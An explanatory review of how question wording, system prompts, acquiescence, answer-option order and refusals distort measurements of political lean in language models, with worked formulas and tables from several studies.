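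Averages of this kind can hide whether a model switches sides or only softens its answer. Among the seven models with publicly available weights, the change of terms made the model switch sides in 24.0% of multiple-choice pairs and 9.8% of free-text pairs. The free-text figure is uncertain, because it ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on which model scored the answers. The three closed models switched less often, but they differed greatly. GPT-6 Luna switched sides in 20.9% of multiple-choice pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in fewer than 1%.

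The effect of word choice also varied by topic. Switching terms moved answers by about 1.1 points on the war in Gaza and 1.0 on gun control, but by only 0.28 on immigration, even though immigration has some of the best-known pairs of rival terms.

For comparison, Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also left the questions unchanged and told the models that the user was liberal or conservative. The answers for the two kinds of user differed by 0.61 to 1.48 points, depending on the model. Changing a question's vocabulary can therefore move an answer about as much as stating the user's politics openly. Both results would make sense if the models treat partisan words as a clue to the user's views, but the experiment does not show why the answers moved.

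The multiple-choice result for premises is harder to interpret. The two versions were separate statements, one for each side, and the researchers scored agreement with them in opposite directions. A model that agreed with every statement would therefore appear to follow each premise, even if the political content didn't affect its answers. That can't be the whole explanation, because in eight of the ten models the premise effect was larger in free text, where there was no statement to agree with. But in free text the model may only have been discussing the premise it was given, and a scorer could mistake that for support.

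The terms and premises of the side that liberal users tend to favour together moved answers by 0.74 points on average, compared with more neutral questions from national election surveys. Those of the other side moved answers by only 0.23 points. A questionnaire written mostly in progressive vocabulary might therefore exaggerate a model's left lean more than one in conservative vocabulary would hide it. This is tentative because the survey questions also differed in content.

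### Instructions about how to answer

Instructions can change a result even when the political question stays the same. In 2026 the *Washington Post* put political questions to six chatbots and counted how many answers gave only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones, or both. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, compared with 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These percentages are not comparable with PCT scores because the chatbots wrote their own answers instead of choosing from a list.

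The *Post* had used a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that a model receives before the user's question. In it, the *Post* told the chatbots to write no more than 30 words at a ninth-grade reading level, to avoid the first person, and not to give "the essay" a title. An independent replication with two of the models removed these instructions in steps. The table shows the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments.

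| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The *Post*'s published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Replication with the same instructions | About 80% | 38.0% |
| Word limit removed | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Whole system prompt removed | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Fringe questions also removed | 15.8% | 0% |

Removing the instructions without changing the questions lowered the figure for GPT-5.5 by about 46 points. The word limit is the easiest part to explain, since 30 words leave little room to argue both sides. The word "essay" may also have contributed, because many essays argue for one side, but the differences between versions with and without it were within the margin of error.

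The figure in the last row of the table fell because this step removed the questions most likely to produce a one-sided answer, not because of a wording effect. The model's answers were the same in both rows. The step kept only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. It dropped, for example, a question about whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources. The percentages fit a set of 30 questions, each asked five times, of which 19 remained. If so, GPT-5.5 gave 51 one-sided left answers out of 150 without the system prompt, and 36 of them were among the 55 answers to the dropped questions. The other 15 were among the 95 answers to the remaining questions.

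A chatbot can present both sides and still prefer one, and the lean remained when one-sided answers became less common. When the replication scored the same 95 answers for any preference at all, 72.6% of those from GPT-5.5 leaned at least slightly left, compared with 29.5% of those from Claude. Other language models did this scoring, so the exact figures depend on how those models rated the answers. The instructions mostly determined whether the model had room to mention the other side, so the fall from 80% to 15.8% doesn't mean that changing them removed a bias they had created.

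Instructions can also include a request for balance. Andrew Hall and coauthors found that users considered a model's answers less biased and of higher quality when it was told to take a neutral stance, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. Auditors therefore need to publish their full instructions, including those that seem to affect only formatting.

### Why one audit finds almost no effect

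These results seem to conflict with the audit by Sakhawat and colleagues. Sakhawat and colleagues gave seven models the ten lead-ins from Röttger and colleagues and measured how much of the variation in scores came from the model and how much from the lead-in. On the economic axis of the PCT, the model accounted for 96.9% of the variation and the lead-in for 0.5%. On the social axis, the figures were 94.8% and 0.6%.

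The calculation treats the score of model $m$ with lead-in $p$ as a sum of four parts:

$$x_{mp}=\mu+a_m+b_p+r_{mp}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all the scores, $a_m$ is how far the model's average lies from $\mu$, $b_p$ is the average shift that a lead-in causes across the seven models, and $r_{mp}$ is the remainder. Each percentage is the variation in one part divided by the total variation.

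The total variation includes differences between models, so the lead-in's share depends on which models are tested. Suppose changing the lead-in shifts every model's score with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If the models' averages have a standard deviation of 3 points, the lead-in accounts for 0.25/(9 + 0.25), or about 3% of the variation. If the models' averages have a standard deviation of only 0.5 points, it accounts for half. Kamal and colleagues analysed each model separately, so their total excludes differences between models. Röttger and colleagues reported the distance in points rather than as a share of variation.

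The lead-in's share also leaves out any shift that differs from model to model. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, Mistral scored further left when asked how it "perceived" a statement than it did with the comparison wording, while GPT-3.5 scored less far left. Averaging over the two models would largely cancel these shifts, and most of the effect would end up in the remainder, $r_{mp}$. Sakhawat and colleagues ran each combination of model and lead-in only once, so their remainder mixes such model-specific shifts with random variation from sampling at a temperature of 0.7.

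Even so, the remainder and the lead-in's share together make up only about 3% of the variation on the economic axis. If the seven models' averages had a standard deviation of 3 points, a single model's score would vary by about 0.5 points from one lead-in to another, and its highest and lowest scores across the ten lead-ins would typically be about 1.7 points apart. Random sampling could explain much of that, because many models in the main audit varied by similar amounts when an identical prompt was repeated. The seven models are newer than Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5, and may be less sensitive to the lead-in. The prompt may also have reduced the lead-in's effect, because the ten versions differed by only one line, which followed a long description of the task, the options and the answer format.

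The analysis can't detect a shift that affects all the models equally. All seven received the same statements inside the same description of an academic survey. If that material moved every model two points to the left, $\mu$ would change by two points, but differences between models would still account for 96.9% of the variation. Sakhawat and colleagues kept the original statements because, they argue, anyone who rewords a standardised test has to validate it again. This keeps their scores comparable with other PCT results but leaves the effect of the statements' wording unmeasured. Their figures are good evidence that a model that scores to the left of another with one lead-in will usually do so with the rest, but they can't show how far left either model would be if the statements were reworded.

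## What if a model tends to agree, or to disagree, whatever the statement?

On a questionnaire made of statements, such as the PCT, the score depends on which ones the respondent agrees with. Braun cites Krosnick's estimate that acquiescence, the tendency to agree whatever the statement, is around 10% in people, which would turn an even split of opinion into an apparent majority of 60%. People may agree to save effort, or because they don't like to contradict whoever they assume is behind the questionnaire. Braun lists Hill and Roberts (2023) among the researchers who have found acquiescence in answers to political questions.

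A chatbot may have the same tendency or the opposite one, and either could pass for a political lean.

### How agreement turns into a score

An item's keying is the side of the political scale that agreement with it counts toward. Agreeing that "the freer the market, the freer the people" counts as right-wing, while agreeing that "all authority should be questioned" counts as libertarian. If a questionnaire has equal numbers of items keyed to each side, someone who agrees with everything ends up in the middle. Otherwise, their score leans to one side even though they haven't expressed a political view.

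Suppose a test has $n_L$ items keyed left and $n_R$ keyed right, each worth one point. A respondent who ignores the content and agrees with probability $p$ has an expected score, counted towards the left, of

$$(n_L-n_R)(2p-1)$$

If agreeing counts as left-leaning on eight items and right-leaning on two, a respondent with a 60% chance of agreeing with each item scores, on average, 1.2 points to the left. A respondent with a 40% chance scores 1.2 points to the right. With five items of each kind, both average zero.

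### The imbalance in the Political Compass Test

To reconstruct the PCT's unpublished weights, Debevc and colleagues submitted 372 random sets of answers and fitted a model to the resulting scores. The model's predictions were typically off by about 0.003 points on 50 sets they had kept aside. They found that 18 items affect the economic axis, 43 affect the social axis, and one, on restricting "predator multinationals", affects neither.

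On the economic axis, agreement counts as left-wing for nine items and as right-wing for the other nine. The social items split 12 to 31. Switching from one extreme answer to the other moves the social score by an average of 0.47 points per item, so an extreme answer is worth about half of that, measured from the middle. Giving the same extreme answer to every item therefore moves the social score by roughly

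$$\frac{(31-12)\times 0.47}{2}\approx 4.5\text{ points}$$

Debevc and colleagues report 4.36 points, slightly less because some items have more weight than others. The economic score stays at 0.0. A weaker tendency that moved 10 percentage points of a model's answers on every item from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" would shift its social score by only about 0.9 points.

The direction of the shift is less clear. Debevc and colleagues report the 4.36-point shift for a model that always answers "strongly disagree", and they call the result authoritarian. But elsewhere in the paper, they count rejecting "an eye for an eye" or a claim of racial superiority as libertarian. They also found that an instruction encouraging agreement moved models towards the authoritarian end. If most of the social items work this way, constant disagreement would look libertarian, though the shift would be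 the same size.

Almost all chatbots score as libertarian. If disagreement counts as libertarian on most social items, a model that tends to reject statements would look more libertarian than it is. That tendency alone couldn't explain the most extreme results. In the audit by Sakhawat and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged −7.8 on the social axis, but constant disagreement could produce a shift of only 4.36 points. Constant disagreement can't explain its economic score of −6.5 either, because the nine items where disagreeing counts as left-wing cancel the nine where it counts as right-wing.

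The instruction that encouraged agreement shows the effect of the imbalance. It told the models to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". When models wrote an answer before choosing an option, the instruction moved the social score towards the authoritarian end in all 12 model variants, by 0.59 to 3.12 points. The economic score moved by at most 0.81 points, and hardly at all in some variants. Agreement with the racial-superiority statement rose by an average of 1.32 steps on the four-step answer scale, and agreement that a one-party state is more efficient rose by 1.22. These are among the largest changes, which the researchers picked out after seeing the results. The mention of a safety filter may also have affected such statements more than others, so a tendency to agree may not explain the whole shift.

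### Why reversed statements help and shuffled options don't

Researchers often shuffle the answer options to cancel a preference for the first option or for the letter A. This works because "A" then stands for "strongly agree" as often as for "strongly disagree". But a model that tends to choose the word "agree" will choose it wherever it appears, so shuffling doesn't change its score.

Reversing the statement changes what agreement means politically. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, use an equation that separates the two influences on an answer:

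$$x=m+k(\theta-m)+b+\varepsilon$$

Here $x$ is the answer, $m$ the midpoint of the scale, $\theta$ the respondent's position on the subject, $b$ the pull towards one end of the answer scale, and $\varepsilon$ random variation. The keying $k$ is +1 for an original statement and −1 for a reversed one. Reversal therefore flips the effect of the respondent's position but leaves the pull unchanged. If $F$ is the average answer to the original statements and $R$ the average answer to the reversed ones, the estimates are

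$$\hat\theta=m+\frac{F-R}{2},\qquad \hat b=\frac{F+R}{2}-m$$

Suppose a model rates the statement "The rich are too highly taxed" from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 4 for "strongly agree", with a midpoint of 2.5. It averages 2.9 on this statement and 3.3 on its reversal. From the first score alone, the model seems to agree mildly. But agreeing with the reversal means disagreeing with the original, so the 3.3 counts as 1.7. The average of 2.9 and 1.7 is 2.3, which is slight disagreement. The two raw scores average 3.1, which is 0.6 above the midpoint, and this difference measures the model's tendency to agree with either statement.

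The calculation assumes that the second statement is the exact opposite of the first, and such opposites are hard to write. "The rich are not too highly taxed" is the logical opposite of "The rich are too highly taxed", but disagreeing with it creates a double negative. "The rich are taxed too lightly" is easier to read, but someone who thinks taxes on the rich are about right will disagree with both statements and so appear to disagree whatever the statement.

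Ceron and colleagues used both methods for their voting-advice statements. Native speakers wrote one version of each statement by adding a word such as "not". For the other version, they altered as few words as possible, changing the main verb or, if that didn't work, the key adjective.

Models can misread statements that are reversed by adding "not". Hasan and colleagues tested 29 models on logic questions, comparing questions containing "incorrect" or "invalid" with otherwise identical ones containing "not correct" or "not valid". Accuracy was 52.3% with the single-word negatives and 33.6% with "not". Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 78.5% to 17.5%. This is probably because "Is it not correct that...?" can sound like a request to say yes. A questionnaire statement with "not" is less ambiguous than such a question, but a researcher still has to check that the model understands the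 reversal before treating a contradiction as acquiescence.

### Early tests with opposite statements

*The politics of AI*, a commentary from the American think tank Brookings, describes a test from April 2023. ChatGPT received political assertions and their opposites in separate conversations and was allowed to answer only "Support" or "Not support". Each assertion was tested three times.

On five of the listed issues, ChatGPT's answers were consistent and left-leaning. For example, it supported the claim that higher taxes on people with high incomes would benefit society, and did not support the claim that such taxes wouldn't. It gave similar pairs of answers on abortion, undocumented immigrants, single-payer healthcare and a ban on the sale of semi-automatic weapons. A general tendency to agree or disagree can't explain these pairs.

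On three other issues, ChatGPT answered "Not support" to both a statement and its opposite. The issues were universal basic income, American intervention abroad to promote democracy, and "stand your ground" gun laws, which widen the right to use force in self-defence. A researcher who asked only whether these gun laws benefit society would have recorded a left-leaning answer, and one who asked only whether they do not would have recorded a right-leaning one.

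ChatGPT may have been consistent in answering "not support" both to the statement that a basic income is good policy and to the statement that it is bad policy. Brookings, which treats such pairs as inconsistent, had told it to consider only facts and to say whether they supported the statement. A careful person might well think the facts don't settle the question, and "not support" would then be a reasonable answer to both statements. In that case, it would be a mistake to score the answer as opposition.

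### Is the pull towards "no" or towards disagreement?

Braun's 2025 study had far more data, though its questions were not political. Braun used nine classification tasks on legal texts and worded each question in several ways. The neutral version offered two options, such as "valid" or "void" for a contract clause. Other versions were "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?"

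The table shows how often each model rejected the first option ("valid" in this example) on the 3,394 English questions. The percentages come from Braun's published counts. In the last column, rejecting the option means answering "yes".

| Model | Neutral choice | "Is this...?" | "Do you agree...?" | "Do you disagree...?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 41% | 33% | 59% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 20% | 62% | 58% | 78% |
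| Gemma 2 27B | 12% | 29% | 25% | 53% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 48% | 63% | 62% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 63% | 58% | 57% |

Braun inferred a pull towards the word "no" itself because, in four of the five models, "no" was more common under "Do you disagree...?" than the second option had been in the neutral version. But "no" should be compared with the first option here, because a consistent model would say "no, I don't disagree" as often as it had chosen that option. Every model said it less often. GPT-4o, for example, chose the first option on 63% of the neutral questions but answered "no" to "Do you disagree...?" on only 43%.

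The counts better fit a tendency to reject whatever the question proposes, since rejection became more common in every version and every model, even where rejecting required answering "yes". Some models may also have misread "disagree". Because the neutral version always named the same option first, a preference for the first option could have inflated the starting figures. Braun's study is good evidence that these models don't show human-like acquiescence in English, but it is weaker evidence about what they do instead.

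### The direction depends on the model

Every question in the logic test by Hasan and colleagues has a correct answer, so the test can separate a habit of answering "yes" or "no" from a judgement about the question. They subtracted each model's accuracy on questions where "no" was correct from its accuracy on questions where "yes" was correct. A model that always answers "yes" scores +1, and one that always answers "no" scores −1.

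The results ranged from −0.66 for a small Gemma 4 model to +0.84 for the smallest Qwen 3 model. GPT-5.4-mini scored −0.34. Claude Opus 4.7 scored −0.25 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored +0.10, so models from the same developer can differ in direction. Only 9 of the 29 models did better than chance on the answer they handled worse. The habit also appeared in questions without negation. The researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning where they could, so a chatbot that reasons before answering may do better.

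In a study closer to political questionnaires, Meyer and colleagues gave 56 models a 300-item personality test and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people. The test has roughly equal numbers of original and reversed statements, and a person who agrees with "I worry about things" usually disagrees with "I keep my cool". People's average answers to the two kinds of statement therefore had a negative correlation, between −0.69 and −0.82 depending on the trait. Across the models the correlation was between +0.61 and +0.81, which means that models that agreed more with one kind of statement also tended to agree more with its opposite.

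The researchers turned each correlation $\rho$ into the share of the differences between respondents that comes from the pull rather than from personality:

$$\frac{1+\rho}{2}$$

That share was 9–16% in people and 81–90% in models. Some models tended towards high answers and others towards low ones. Five of the 56 models gave the same answer to all 300 items.

These percentages describe differences between models, not what makes up any one model's score. Chatbots trained to be similarly calm and friendly differ little in personality, so even a moderate response bias would account for most of the differences between their scores. Their political positions may vary more. The bias may also not be acquiescence in the strict sense of agreeing with statements regardless of their content. The main pattern held when the researchers reversed the order of the answer scale on every item, but a model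 that prefers high numbers would produce the same pattern in either order.

The finding still weakens a common argument for trusting a score. Researchers often treat consistent answers across items as evidence that a questionnaire measures one underlying trait. They summarise this consistency with Cronbach's alpha, which is close to 1 when it is high. When nearly all the items were keyed the same way, the models reached alphas of 0.85 to 0.96, which would normally count as very good. When the keying was balanced, the consistency almost disappeared, because it had come from the models' habit of agreeing or disagreeing whatever the statement.

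Sakhawat and colleagues found that the choice of model explained 94.8% of the variation in social scores on the Political Compass Test. Some of that variation could reflect how readily each model agrees with any statement. Changing the lead-in or repeating the test would not reveal this, because Meyer and colleagues found that a model's tendency to agree or disagree is stable across similar kinds of questionnaire. The economic scores are less affected because that axis balances statements where agreeing counts as left-wing with statements where it counts as right-wing.

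Commercial models had a weaker tendency than open ones to agree or disagree whatever the statement. On a scale where the average person scored 0.09, commercial models averaged 0.23 and open ones 0.48.

### When a misread reversal looks like agreement

*Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė) measured acquiescence with a balanced index borrowed from cross-national survey research. It takes the average agreement with the original items, $F$, and with the reversed items, $R$, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

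$$\text{index}=\frac{F+R}{2}-0.5$$

The researchers told each model to answer a Lithuanian workplace survey as particular employees would, then compared the results with real employees' answers. The figures therefore describe role-play rather than the models' default answers. Each group of items counts equally, whatever its size, which matters because only 13 of the 68 items were reversed.

The median of 47 ordinary language models was slightly above the human average, by 0.21 human standard deviations. The researchers also tested 14 "decision models", which return a probability for each point on the answer scale instead of writing text. Their scores ranged from −0.27 to +3.54. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, available in both forms, scored +0.53 when it wrote its answers and +1.48 as a decision model. However, the prompts also differed, and the two services may not run the same model.

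A high index can have two different causes. Solar Decide Flash, which had the highest, agreed far more than people with both original and reversed items, as a model with a general tendency to agree would. Microsoft-Decision-1 scored +2.68, but it agreed slightly less than people with the original items and far more with the reversed ones. On the statement "I usually resist new ideas", it averaged 3.86 out of 5, while the employees averaged 1.86. It seems to have answered most negative statements as if they were positive. Correcting for acquiescence would not fix its score, because the correction works only if the model interprets reversed items correctly.

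A low index can also be misleading. Typical ordinary models agreed less than people with the original items and more with the reversed ones, and the two differences nearly cancelled out. The index alone would not show that these models distinguished less sharply than people between a statement and its opposite, so researchers who use it should also report $F$ and $R$ separately.

### Does the libertarian-left result survive balanced keying?

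Debevc and colleagues partly address this problem for the PCT. For each item, they checked whether the model's most likely answer fell on the left or libertarian side. A model that gave the same answer to every social item could appear to lean one way on 31 of the 43, or 72%. To prevent this, they calculated the share of left or libertarian answers separately for items where agreeing counts as left or libertarian and items where disagreeing does, then averaged the two shares. A model that always gives the same answer then scores 50%.

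With no persona, the largest Gemma 3 model chose the left side on 71% of the economic items and the libertarian side on 70% of the social ones. For the largest Qwen 3 model, the figures were 67% and 69%. The smallest Gemma model scored 50% on both axes, the same as if it had ignored the statements. A general tendency to agree or disagree therefore can't explain the larger models' libertarian-left answers.

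It may still exaggerate how far their scores are from the centre. The balanced measure counts the answers on each side without weighting them, so it can't show how many points of a social score come from the imbalance in keying. The eight models were all open, with at most 32 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the largest commercial chatbots.

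## How do the answer options affect the result?

A tendency to agree can shift a model's score because of how the statements are keyed, and the answer options can shift it too. A model may favour the first option or the one labelled "A", regardless of its wording. If no option fits what the model would otherwise write, it has to take a side or break the format.

### What the options do to people

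The order of the options usually has only a modest effect on people's answers, according to *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, which cites Krosnick and Alwin (1987) and Holbrook et al. (2007).

Which options people get usually matters more. In split-ballot experiments in the 1970s, Schuman and Presser found that offering a middle option often raised the share of people who chose it by 10 to 20 percentage points, with little change in the balance between the two sides among everyone else. Explicitly letting people say they had no opinion typically moved about a fifth of them into "don't know".

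In a study published in 1980, George Bishop and colleagues asked people around Cincinnati about the "Public Affairs Act of 1975", a law that did not exist. About a third gave an opinion on it. Far fewer did so when the interviewer first asked whether they had one. The Political Compass Test (PCT) offers neither a middle option nor "don't know", so a chatbot with no opinion on a statement has no matching answer to choose.

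### A preference for "A" or for the top of the list?

In most questionnaires the first option is also option A, so a model that keeps choosing it could be following either the position or the letter. To find out which, a researcher has to vary the two separately, for example by running the letters D, C, B, A down the page. A model that follows the letter "A" will then pick the last option, while one that follows the position will still pick the first.

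Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, tested 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, on 25 questions from the American Community Survey. The US Census Bureau uses this survey to ask about matters such as sex, income and health insurance. The researchers recorded the probability of each answer letter and repeated every question with the answers in many different orders. Across all these orders, a model that responds only to the content should choose each of the $k$ letters equally often, so they measured the preference for "A" as

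$$P(\text{“A”})-\frac{1}{k}$$

A model that picks "A" 80% of the time on two-option questions has a preference score of 0.3. All the models substantially preferred "A", and the preference was strongest in those with a few billion parameters or fewer. Instruction training did not remove it. The preference remained when "A" appeared elsewhere in the list, so the letter itself had an effect. With GPT-2, reversing the two answers to the question about sex could turn a mostly male simulated population into a mostly female one.

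In a later study, *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in LLM Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) found that models tended to choose answers towards the end of the list. They tested nine models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, on 62 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. They asked each model the original and eleven altered versions of every question, each version 25 times, and collected 167,400 answers in total.

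All nine models chose an option more often when it came last than when it came first. For Llama 3.1 8B the ratio was more than 20 to 1, so it chose the option in fewer than 5% of its answers when it came first. It is less certain that position caused this, because the paper describes the reversal in two ways. In its worked example, each number stays attached to its wording when the list is reversed, so only the position changes. But in its description of the method, the numbers are reassigned, and a preference for high numbers would then give the same result.

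The two studies used different formats, which may explain why one found a bias towards "A" and the other a bias towards options at the end of the list. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared the probabilities of letters and included many base models. Rupprecht and colleagues let instruction-trained models write out a number. The direction of the bias in one study is therefore a poor guide to its direction in another.

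Larger models gave more consistent answers. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro often gave exactly the same spread of answers to more than half of the questions after a change, while Llama 3.2 1B did so for fewer than 5% on average. Combining a reworded question with reversed options changed answers the most in eight of the nine models.

*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) varied whether the options ran in ascending or descending order, and whether the model had to reply with a number or with the full text of an option. These changes often shifted the model's answers by more than people's answers differ between cultures. A study that compares a model with several national populations could therefore find a different closest match just by changing the format.

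### What is left after adjusting for order

When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged the answers to each question over different orders of the answer options, the base models' answers were spread almost evenly across the options, regardless of the question or the model's size.

The study measured the spread of answers with normalised entropy, which is 0 when all the probability is on one answer and 1 when it is divided equally. Among Americans, entropy varies greatly from question to question. For example, the population is split almost evenly by sex, but most people answer "no" when asked whether they have given birth in the past year. The base models' answers had similar entropy on both questions even before the adjustment, and an entropy of about 1 afterwards. Most of the differences between these models had come from the order and labels of the options.

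Instruction-trained models varied more from question to question, but their adjusted answers were still closer to an even split than to the census. GPT-4 came nearest to the American population, but its answers were closer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

An even split across the answer options is a reasonable response when a questionnaire asks a language model about its sex or income. The result matters for politics because Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found a similar pattern in opinion surveys, including about 1,500 questions from the Pew panel. Models appeared to agree most with the groups whose opinions were most evenly divided. Santurkar and colleagues had reported in 2023 that base models best matched people with lower incomes, political moderates, and Protestants or Roman Catholics. In these surveys, those groups' answers came closest to an even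 split, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out, so a model that ignored the questions could look like a moderate.

The models in that study are now old. Three especially heavily trained chat models, Llama 2 70B Chat and two versions of Llama 3, did not fit the pattern even before the adjustment. As the balanced-keying results showed, the largest Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models still favoured the left and libertarian sides when the researchers balanced the order and labels of the options.

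### Reversing the options four ways

Debevc and colleagues balanced the options with four arrangements. They reversed the wording of the options, the answer keys (the letters or numbers the model replies with), both, or neither. With letters as keys, the arrangements look like this:

| Arrangement | First line | Second line | Third line | Last line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | A: strongly disagree | B: disagree | C: agree | D: strongly agree |
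| Wording reversed | A: strongly agree | B: agree | C: disagree | D: strongly disagree |
| Keys reversed | D: strongly disagree | C: disagree | B: agree | A: strongly agree |
| Both reversed | D: strongly agree | C: agree | B: disagree | A: strongly disagree |

A model that always picks the first line answers "strongly disagree" in two arrangements and "strongly agree" in the other two. A model that always picks "A" does the same, but not in the same two arrangements. On the PCT, the opposite answers cancel, so both models score at the centre of both axes, which is also the expected result of random guessing. With the standard arrangement alone, always picking the first line would produce the 4.36-point social shift described earlier. The reversals don't change the answers of a model that always picks the word "agree", as explained in the previous section.

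For each model, the researchers drew 300 prompt configurations, each a combination of wording, instructions, options, order and language. Each arrangement appeared in about 75 of them, so the opposite answers cancel when averaged across configurations. The arrangement had a statistically clear effect on both axes in all seven models above one billion parameters, which suggests that the format partly determined the answers even in models with a clear lean.

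The reversal also has a less obvious consequence. Suppose that a share $w$ of a model's probability always goes to one position or letter, and that the rest follows the statements and would by itself give a score of $s$. If the pull is equally strong in all four arrangements, the averaged score is

$$(1-w)\,s+w\cdot 0=(1-w)\,s$$

Averaging over the arrangements of the answer options removes a false lean caused by a preference for one letter, but it also makes a real lean look smaller. If the statements alone would put a model at −6, but half of its probability goes to "A" whichever answer that letter labels, the model scores −3. A model that leans half as far and isn't affected by the letters would get the same score.

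### Why a score near zero is not evidence of moderation

If $w$ is 1, the score is zero and contains no political information. To tell such a model from a moderate one, Debevc and colleagues counted how often the model's most likely answer was one of the two "strongly" options. They used this count together with the shares of left-side and libertarian-side answers described in the previous section. A model whose answers were spread evenly over the four options would get 50% on every measure.

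| Gemma 3 model | "Strongly" answers, economic | Left-side answers | "Strongly" answers, social | Libertarian-side answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, default answers | 79% | 50% | 78% | 50% |
| 27B, default answers | 61% | 71% | 57% | 70% |
| 27B, told to be a centrist | 21% | 64% | 26% | 71% |

The smallest model chose a "strongly" option for almost four in five of its answers, but it still scored near the centre of the compass because those answers were equally likely to point in either direction and cancelled out. The high share of strong answers would be expected if the model mostly picked the first or last option in the list, since the "strongly" options are always at the ends.

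When told to be a centrist, the 27B model mostly chose the mild options, but it still took the left or libertarian side nearly as often as before. Its score moved towards the centre because its answers became milder.

A model that guesses can also score away from the centre. Using the reconstructed PCT weights, Debevc and colleagues calculated that purely random answers have a variance of 3.91 on the economic axis and 1.54 on the social axis, or standard deviations of about 2.0 and 1.2 points. A single economic score of −1.5 is therefore well within the range of chance. Repeating the test would identify a model that guesses afresh each time, but not one that always picks the same letter.

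### Middle options and "don't know"

Rupprecht and colleagues used World Values Survey questions to test answer options that the PCT lacks. When a scale included a middle option, the answers of Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral 7B moved closer to the centre of the scale. The answers of smaller models shifted inconsistently or not at all. Longer scales also made most models' answers harder to reproduce, so a ten-point scale may add more noise than detail.

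Removing the "don't know" option hardly affected the larger models. Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B moved slightly towards the middle of the scale, perhaps because they had to choose another option when they would have answered "don't know". Survey researchers have observed this shift in people, but none of the nine models showed it consistently.

The models differed widely in how often they chose "don't know", although the prompt told them all they must pick an option. The rate of "don't know" or unusable replies was usually below 10% for Llama 3.3 70B, Phi-3.5 and Mistral 7B, but often above 30% for Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. On questions about elections, Qwen gave no usable answer on the scale in 91.3% of cases, even with the original wording. Adding "This is very important to my research!" and a warning not to refuse made both Chinese models, Qwen and Yi, refuse more often on most topics.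 A test like the PCT, which has no "don't know" option, would not show these differences.

A middle option is a poor substitute for "don't know". *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (Wachter, Radloff and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which the middle of a scale made people's answers more ambiguous. A person who picks "maybe" could hold a moderate view or could be avoiding the question, and a model's "maybe" is ambiguous in the same way.

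### When models are free not to choose

In January 2024, chatbots often gave no usable answer to Political Compass Test (PCT) statements unless the prompt required one. Röttger and colleagues read 100 of these replies and found that only 6% were refusals. In 63% the model argued for both sides of the statement, and in another 22% it argued for one side. Many of the replies contained political content that the test's four answer options could not capture.

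Telling models to answer only with a label did not work equally well on all of them. The researchers tried four instructions, from "Only answer with the label" to a warning that the user would otherwise lose their job and their grandmother would die. The two GPT-4 models almost never complied with any of them. The Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but stopped giving valid answers when the prompt included threats. One version of Mistral 7B complied every time. If a study can score only the models that comply, its sample may be unrepresentative and will depend partly on the instruction it uses.

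The team then removed the options and asked that Mistral model and GPT-3.5 to write texts such as a blog post giving an opinion on the statement. They still told the models to take a clear stance. GPT-4 classified each text as agreeing, disagreeing or neither, and its labels matched human judgements almost perfectly on a sample of 200.

GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the 62 statements when choosing from the list of answers but mostly disagreed with them when writing freely. Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model switched from mostly disagreeing to mostly agreeing on any statement. Even when writing freely, GPT-3.5 contradicted itself across the ten prompts on 13 statements, and Mistral did so on 10.

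Röttger and colleagues conclude that open-ended answers were more right-leaning and more libertarian than multiple-choice answers, but a general tendency to disagree in writing could explain much of this. Their percentages are consistent with 4 of 6 changed answers on economic items moving to the right for GPT-3.5, and 7 of 10 for Mistral. Disagreeing counts as right-wing on half of the economic items, so these numbers are too small to show a shift to the right beyond what disagreement alone could produce.

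On the social axis, 11 of 13 changes for GPT-3.5 and 9 of 13 for Mistral were towards the libertarian side. Since every change was from agreement to disagreement, disagreement must count as libertarian on most of these items. If disagreement counts as libertarian on 31 of the 43 social items, a model that simply disagreed more often would make about 72% of its changes in that direction. The experiment therefore shows that answers depend heavily on the format, but it is weaker evidence of which format reveals the model's politics.

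### Separating refusal from lean

A forced score combines the side a model would take with its willingness to take one. Wachter and colleagues estimated these separately with item response theory, a family of statistical models that place respondents and questions on a common scale. In the first stage, the probability that a model avoids statement $i$ is, in the standard form,

$$P(\text{avoid}_i)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_i(\theta-\beta_i)}}$$

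Here $\theta$ is the model's general tendency to avoid taking a stance, $\beta_i$ is the value of $\theta$ at which a model avoids taking a stance on the statement half the time, and $\alpha_i$ is how sharply the statement separates evasive models from forthcoming ones. The second stage uses only the answers that took a stance, and estimates a left–right position from the four degrees of agreement without assuming equal steps between them.

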